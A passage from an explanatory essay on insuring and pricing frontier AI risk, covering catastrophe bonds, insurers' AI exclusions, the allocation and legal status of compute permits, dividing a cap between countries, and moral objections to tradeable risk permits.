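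He criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid the government for indemnity, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His own recommendation to base the fee on effective compute has a similar weakness. Unless the fee also reflected each developer's safeguards, a careful lab would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

The government would spend some of the fees on safety research through "quadratic financing", in which a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that benefits several developers, although developers could abuse it by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

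*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation may leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout replies that the public already bears this risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help disaster victims.

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that developers who risk everyone's lives should compensate people now, since nobody would be left to compensate after extinction. One reader estimated the payment by valuing the world at 20 times its yearly output and using the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100. Spread over 77 years, the payment would be about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 a person. With the AI experts' 3% risk, it would be nearly $100 a person a year.

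Readers asked who would set the price, since no later event would correct a wrong one. Another reader pointed out that some people would refuse any sum, so developers could never buy everyone's consent. Soares agreed that the idea was underspecified and said he was making a point of principle, not proposing a policy.

Vaniver proposes pricing AI risk through a secondary risk market, in which rival insurers bet on the chance of an accident. Car insurers that charge too little soon find out from their claims, but without such bets, an insurer of catastrophes might not find out for decades. The regulator could require more betting to improve the estimate, but this would tie up more capital. For extinction, *Secondary Risk Markets* instead relies on both ordinary insurance and bets on short-term questions, such as how a lawsuit against an AI company will end.

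### How a catastrophe bond would work

With a catastrophe bond, investors put up the money before any disaster. Suppose they pay $100 million into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets as collateral. An AI lab pays them a spread of 6%, or $6 million a year, on top of what those assets earn. If a defined event, the trigger, occurs, the collateral pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond matures.

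The annual probability of the trigger can be estimated from

p = s / (m × L)

Here s is the spread, m is the spread investors demand as a multiple of the expected loss, and L is the share of the principal they would lose. If investors demand three times the expected loss and would lose everything, a 6% spread implies a probability of about 2%. If they would lose only half, it implies 4%. The result depends just as much on the multiple, which *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) puts at roughly 2 to 5 for past bonds. If investors would lose everything, the same 6% spread could therefore imply anything from 1.2% to 3%.

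AI bonds would probably need to pay a higher multiple of expected loss than hurricane bonds. Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to crash, so investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a payment of 10–14%. Dividing 14% by three would give an annual risk of 4.7%, more than twice what they assume.

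Reti and Weil would also tie each lab's payment to a safety index based on independent tests of the lab. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. At an annual rate of 14% of the cover, one lab's payment would buy about $71 million. A better safety score that lowered the rate to 10% would save the lab less than $3 million a year for the same cover. Reti and Weil estimate that frontier labs already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the discount would hardly affect the labs' decisions. Reti and Weil expect the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, especially if the law required labs to issue bonds.

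The trigger is the hardest part to design. If the bond pays when a court awards damages, victims may wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of money without permission, would allow faster payment, but one reader asked whether this would work if the money were in the name of a person whom the AI system controls. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over which lab was responsible, but a careless lab would impose costs on careful ones. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure as a case where measurable triggers did not match the actual losses.

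Reti and Weil suggest releasing the bond money into escrow after a measurable failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability. They also argue that a lack of buyers would show that the risk was higher than developers had assumed, but it might equally show that investors could not understand the trigger. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would benefit if this market grew.

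### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Insurers spent much of this period limiting their exposure to AI. In 2025 some introduced "absolute" AI exclusions for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Berkley's version excludes claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI.

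*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. An insurer that files a form may not use it. AIG told reporters that it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. In a letter to insurers, the broker Marsh called exclusions a backward step and threatened to send clients elsewhere.

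New policies mostly serve businesses that use AI. Cowbell plans to insure small and medium-sized American companies from 1 January 2027 against AI agents that exceed their authority, leak data or produce unsafe output, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Even Munich Re's $50 million limit is tiny for the largest developers. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, says they would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Insurers rarely publish their prices, so outsiders can't compare one developer's premium with another's.

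No American state is known to require such cover. A law requiring $10 billion of it today would in effect ban frontier training, because no insurer offers that much. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested using insurance to enforce a voluntary industry agreement. An insurer could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally, which might make directors prefer that staff not report problems.

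Nobody is known to have issued a catastrophe bond for harm caused by an AI model. Insurers have considered bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, but these would mainly cover natural disasters (Singh, *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*). The closest existing product is the cyber catastrophe bond. The investment manager Man Group believes these bonds could withstand the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

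### Why AI losses are hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has almost none. As with private regulators, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If five labs each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 61% chance that they would all get through ten years without one. Databases of AI incidents don't make up for the missing claims. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that four of them grew by 30% to 62% a year. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warns that the growth partly reflects more reporting and wider use of AI.

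Insurers also can't easily see which models their clients use or whether those clients have safeguards in place. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this the most basic problem. It cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and struggled with five more. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still can't reliably verify their clients' security.

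AI losses are more dangerous for insurers when many clients use the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $200 million. If all the clients rely on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

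Catastrophe bonds bring in new money but use it inefficiently. A reinsurer can back many policies with the same capital, whereas a bond needs a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover, as a lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* notes. The world's catastrophe bonds are worth about $66 billion in total, according to newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*. If all of them covered AI, they would pay for less than 7% of a $1 trillion accident.

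### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Insurers have a commercial reason to reduce risk, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims to pay. An article from the Institute for Law & AI notes that car insurers offer safety training and install devices that record how people drive. American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. One nuclear insurer also requires its members to join an industry body that does its own inspections. That body once told a power company's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the company's chief executive lost his job.

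Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly. They would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, so no competitor could benefit from their safety research for free. He acknowledges work by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz on why insurers often fall short in reducing their clients' risks, including the cost of monitoring clients. The nuclear record can't show whether insurers made plants safer, because the federal regulator was inspecting the same plants. Trout has since joined an AI insurance company, but he states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research for that article before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

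The best evidence on how insurance affects safety comes from more familiar risks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups. Owners then had to buy private insurance, at prices that depended on the tank. Costly leaks fell by more than 20% because owners closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found the opposite effect for American car insurance between 1970 and 1998. Road deaths rose as compulsory insurance laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, which suggests that insured drivers took less care.

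The difference may depend on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can judge much of a fuel tank's risk of leaking from its age and construction, and the owner can lower the premium by replacing the tank. A car insurer in that period could not see how carefully someone drove between accidents. An insurer of frontier AI would be more like the car insurer unless it could inspect the models and knew which test results predicted a disaster.

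## Who sets the cap, owns the rights and gets the money?

When a government sets the cap in a permit scheme, it decides how much danger the public should accept. An insurer can charge a dangerous lab more, but it can't make that decision. The government also creates rights that may be worth billions of dollars, and it has to decide who gets them before anyone can trade.

### Free permits or a sale?

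Suppose lab A used 100 units of compute last year and lab B is new. The regulator caps the total at 100, and the labs value compute as in the earlier trading example. A ends up using 70 units and B uses 30, at a permit price of $30, no matter who gets the permits first.

Under grandfathering, A receives all 100 permits and B has to buy 30 from it. Under benchmarking, the regulator issues permits in proportion to the customers it expects each lab to serve. If B's more efficient software lets it serve as many customers with 30 units as A can with 70, each lab gets 50 permits. If the government sells the permits, both labs buy all their permits from it.

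| First allocation | A pays or receives | B pays or receives | Government receives | A's final gain | B's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, by past use | Receives $900 | Pays $900 | $0 | $5,450 | $450 |
| Free, by benchmark | Pays $600 | Receives $600 | $0 | $3,950 | $1,950 |
| Sale | Pays $2,100 | Pays $900 | $3,000 | $2,450 | $450 |

The newcomer pays $900 under both grandfathering and a sale, but under grandfathering the money goes to its competitor. Grandfathering gives A $450 more than the $5,000 it would have gained from its compute with no cap. A needed only 85 free permits to break even, so the other 15 are a windfall. An incumbent that expects grandfathering has a reason to support the cap. It also has a reason to use more compute in the year that sets the allocation, since each extra unit would bring it a free permit every year afterwards.

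Customers can pay for permits even when companies get them free. European power companies received most of their permits free from 2005, but each permit they used was one they could no longer sell, so they raised electricity prices to cover its value. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen (2006) estimated that German and Dutch companies passed on 60–100% of the permit price. Since 2013, most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits. AI developers with free permits could raise prices in the same way, unless their customers could easily switch to a model outside the scheme.

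*AI Cap-and-Trade* favours free permits, to keep companies from moving abroad. It rejects equal shares as unfair because OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, would get no more permits than the much smaller Harvey AI and might have to limit how many people it serves. But Harvey could sell its spare permits to OpenAI, so the dispute is over how much OpenAI should pay. The regulator could also keep some free permits for newcomers, as the EU does for new factories.

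### Is a permit property?

The American constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. Congress wrote the sulphur dioxide law to avoid this requirement for emissions permits. Under the Clean Air Act, a permit is a limited authorisation to emit that "does not constitute a property right", and the government can terminate or limit it.

Suppose researchers discover that a model can help build a biological weapon after far less training than anyone expected, and the regulator has to cut the cap from 100 units to 60 within weeks. If it follows the sulphur dioxide precedent, it can cancel 40 permits without paying. If permits are property, it has to buy them back, and the price will rise from $30 to $50 as they become scarce. The 40 permits would then cost $2,000, two-thirds of what the government could have raised by selling all 100 originally.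 In Plan A, buying back half of the 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would cost $8 trillion.

New Zealand made this mistake with fishing rights. In 1986 it gave fishing companies permanent rights to catch a fixed number of tonnes, so the government had to buy rights back whenever it wanted to reduce the catch. Scientists then found that some stocks, particularly slow-growing orange roughy, could support much less fishing than they had thought. Faced with a large bill, the government changed the rights in 1990 to percentages of the total catch it allowed. A compute permit could likewise be a percentage of the cap. After the cut in the example, each permit would cover 0.6 units, and no lab could complain that the regulator had singled it out.

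Someone also needs the legal power to lower the cap, which Congress never gave the Environmental Protection Agency for sulphur dioxide. A compute law could let the regulator lower the cap immediately and require the legislature to confirm the change within a few months.

Labs will pay less for a permit that the government can cancel. If a lab sees a 10% chance of losing a $30 permit before using it, it should offer about $27. The lab may also hesitate to build a data centre that needs permits for ten years. A government could cancel permits to punish a company that criticised it, which is another reason to cut every permit by the same proportion.

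A permit can still count as property in disputes between companies. In 2012 the English High Court treated EU carbon permits as property in a case about permits that a fraudster had taken. A compute law could likewise protect permit owners against theft while denying them compensation from the state.

### Spending the revenue

In countries that lack them, Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, facilities for testing models, and safety research that benefits everyone. If a regulator sold the 12,000 permits in the earlier example at $100,000 each, it would raise $1.2 billion. That would give 60 countries $20 million each, enough for a small testing institute, or American adults less than $5 each.

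The United Nations' Adaptation Fund once relied on similar income. It received 2% of the carbon credits issued for emission-cutting projects in developing countries and sold them to help poor countries cope with climate change. The price of a credit fell from around €20 in 2008 to less than €1 at the end of 2012, and the fund came to depend on donations from governments. An institute that must pay its evaluators every year would need a reserve or some other income in case permit prices collapsed.

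Plan A would spend its much larger revenue mainly in the United States. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan's proposal to distribute most of the fees for compute and robot permits to all American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". The payment would start at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These forecasts assume an unprecedented economic boom. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost roughly $12 trillion, compared with total federal spending of about $7 trillion in 2025.

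A smaller dividend could support several purposes. In April 2026, Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" to fund direct payments, training and independent oversight of AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). His plan does not use tradeable permits.

Voters who receive the permit revenue have a financial stake in the cap. In the two-lab example, the government earns $3,000 by selling 100 permits at $30. It would earn the same by selling 60 at $50, so the emergency cut would not reduce the dividend. But a cut to 40 would raise the price only to $60, and revenue would fall to $2,400. Voters might oppose that cut even if safety required it. If the cap had started at 120, they would have favoured cutting it to 80, where revenue peaks at $3,200.

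### Sharing the income but not the robots

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, the economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka treat Plan A's permits as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Once AI does all essential work, in their model, almost all income comes from owning physical capital such as chips and robots. A person's income is then roughly

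income = (1 − τ)·r·k + T

Here k is the capital the person owns, r is what each unit earns, τ is the tax rate, and T is an equal payment to everyone. Permits raise τ and T but don't change k, so the same few people still own the robots.

Suppose one person in a town of 100 owns all the robots, which earn $10,000 a year. A 50% tax shared equally gives everyone $50, and the owner has $5,050 in total. The town could instead divide half of the robot company's shares equally among its residents and forbid them to sell, an approach known as universal basic capital. In the first year, everyone would have the same income as under the tax. If the robots' earnings then quadrupled, each resident's shares would pay $200, while a payment fixed at $50 would stay at $50.

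Plan A avoids the problem of a fixed payment by linking its dividend to permit revenue. But Growiec and colleagues predict that under a capital tax, the owners would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* also suggests people might want a stronger guarantee. Today the wealthy pay taxes partly because other people's taxes fund a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't. If most people had no capital and no useful work, they would depend on the owners continuing to cooperate in this way.

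Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to about $1,000 because the state was short of money, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. Universal basic capital would give residents a legal claim to the shares themselves, although a legislature could still tax or confiscate them.

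Growiec and colleagues point out that permits are harder to evade than a capital tax because a company has to buy them before it builds anything. But a permit to build applies only to new robots, whereas a tax would apply to existing ones too. If a robot costs $50,000 to make and the permit costs $200,000, someone who already owns a similar robot can sell it for about $250,000. The owner receives a windfall of $200,000 even though the government sells every permit.

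A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argues that if a government believed superintelligence was close and dangerous, it would probably take over the AI companies. The government could then ration compute by direct order and would have little use for a permit market.

### Dividing a cap between countries

An international cap needs an initial division of rights among countries, and the obvious rules for dividing them produce very different results. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). China has perhaps 15%, although its population is four times that of the United States. But China leads in industrial robots, with about 2 million in operation at the end of 2024, compared with about 400,000 in the United States.

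| How the two countries divide 100 permits | Compute: United States | Compute: China | Robots: United States | Robots: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 19 | 81 | 19 | 81 |
| By current stock | 83 | 17 | 17 | 83 |

For compute, a per-person rule strongly favours China and a rule based on current stocks strongly favours the United States. Trading would let American labs buy permits from China, but they would need 64 just to keep their current share, and Congress is unlikely to accept making American companies pay a rival to use their own chips. For robots, a per-person rule would slightly reduce China's lead, so China would prefer a rule based on current stocks. The United States would probably object to both, since either would give China more than four times as many permits as the United States. The robot figures cover only factory robots.

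The countries could negotiate the robot cap later, because it matters less at the start. But they would lose the chance to trade a concession on robots for one on compute. Within the United States, the robot cap could divide the parties, with Democrats wanting a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth.

A rule based on future stocks would encourage each country to build as fast as possible before the deadline. Even a rule based on current stocks may not last. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, roughly in proportion to their existing strength. Many Japanese officers saw the lower limit as an insult. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

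Unequal growth rates can undo any initial division. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, and they started out equal, one would be nine times the size of the other after ten years. A common growth limit, as in Plan A, would prevent this but also preserve the initial ratio, which makes that ratio even more important to negotiate.

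### Why stay outside, and why join

A country outside the agreement can attract the data centres that the cap excludes. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the speed of getting power affects a data centre's returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A lab that can't get a permit faces an even longer delay than one waiting for a grid connection, so it would have a strong reason to build in a country with spare electricity and no cap.

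Suppose a country could earn $10 billion a year by hosting these data centres outside the agreement, while each member receives $4 billion from permit sales. The country would do better to stay out, but if the members stopped selling it advanced chips and its hosting income fell to $1 billion, it would do better to join.

Governments could carry out this threat through export controls, because only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the chip supply and allow sales only to licensed customers. Other countries would have little say in the rules but would follow them in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

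*Introducing Plan A* treats other countries' participation as a nice gesture rather than a necessity, on the grounds that none of them can do much with AI on its own. That underestimates the countries that supply essential equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could therefore demand better terms.

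Export controls also have drawbacks as an incentive. The United Nations notes that compute is already contested because some countries restrict sales of key hardware. A government that has spent years under American export controls may regard the offer of chips as another attempt to control it. Restrictions can also push excluded countries to do more with fewer chips, which gives them less reason to join. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American rules encouraged Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods.

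### Should anyone be able to buy the right to endanger others?

In 1997 the philosopher Michael Sandel argued in the *New York Times* that it was immoral to buy the right to pollute. He imagined a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the $100 fine as a fee for convenience, ignoring the disapproval that a fine expresses. Sandel feared that tradeable permits would make polluting seem like an ordinary purchase rather than a wrong, and weaken people's sense of shared responsibility.

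Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found this effect in an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The researchers removed the fine after 12 weeks, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate. There was no similar rise at the four centres without a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had begun to see the teachers' extra time as a service they could buy.

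Economists can reply that the fine was too low. It was less than 1% of the 1,400-shekel monthly fee, and far fewer parents would have been late if they had been fined 500 shekels each time. They can also point out that a cap would still limit risky training even if labs stopped feeling guilty about it and wanted to do more. And without a scheme, labs impose the risk without paying for it, rather than avoiding it out of moral duty.

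The reply is strong for anything the permits cover. But labs also do safety work that no rule requires, and a lab that has paid for its permits might feel it has done enough. Researchers have not tested whether AI developers would react like the parents in Haifa. If they did, the day-care result suggests that abolishing the permits would not restore their willingness to do this voluntary work.

Sandel later saw some merit in the criticism of his article, because emitting carbon dioxide, which people do whenever they breathe, is not wrong in itself. Using compute isn't wrong in itself either, but exposing billions of people to a risk of death without their consent is harder to excuse. Most of those people would get no money from permit buyers. Most of Plan A's permit fees in the United States would go to American adults, who make up about 3% of the world's population. A government could sell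 permits for ordinary training runs and refuse to sell any for runs above a danger threshold, but people in other countries would still have no vote on that threshold.
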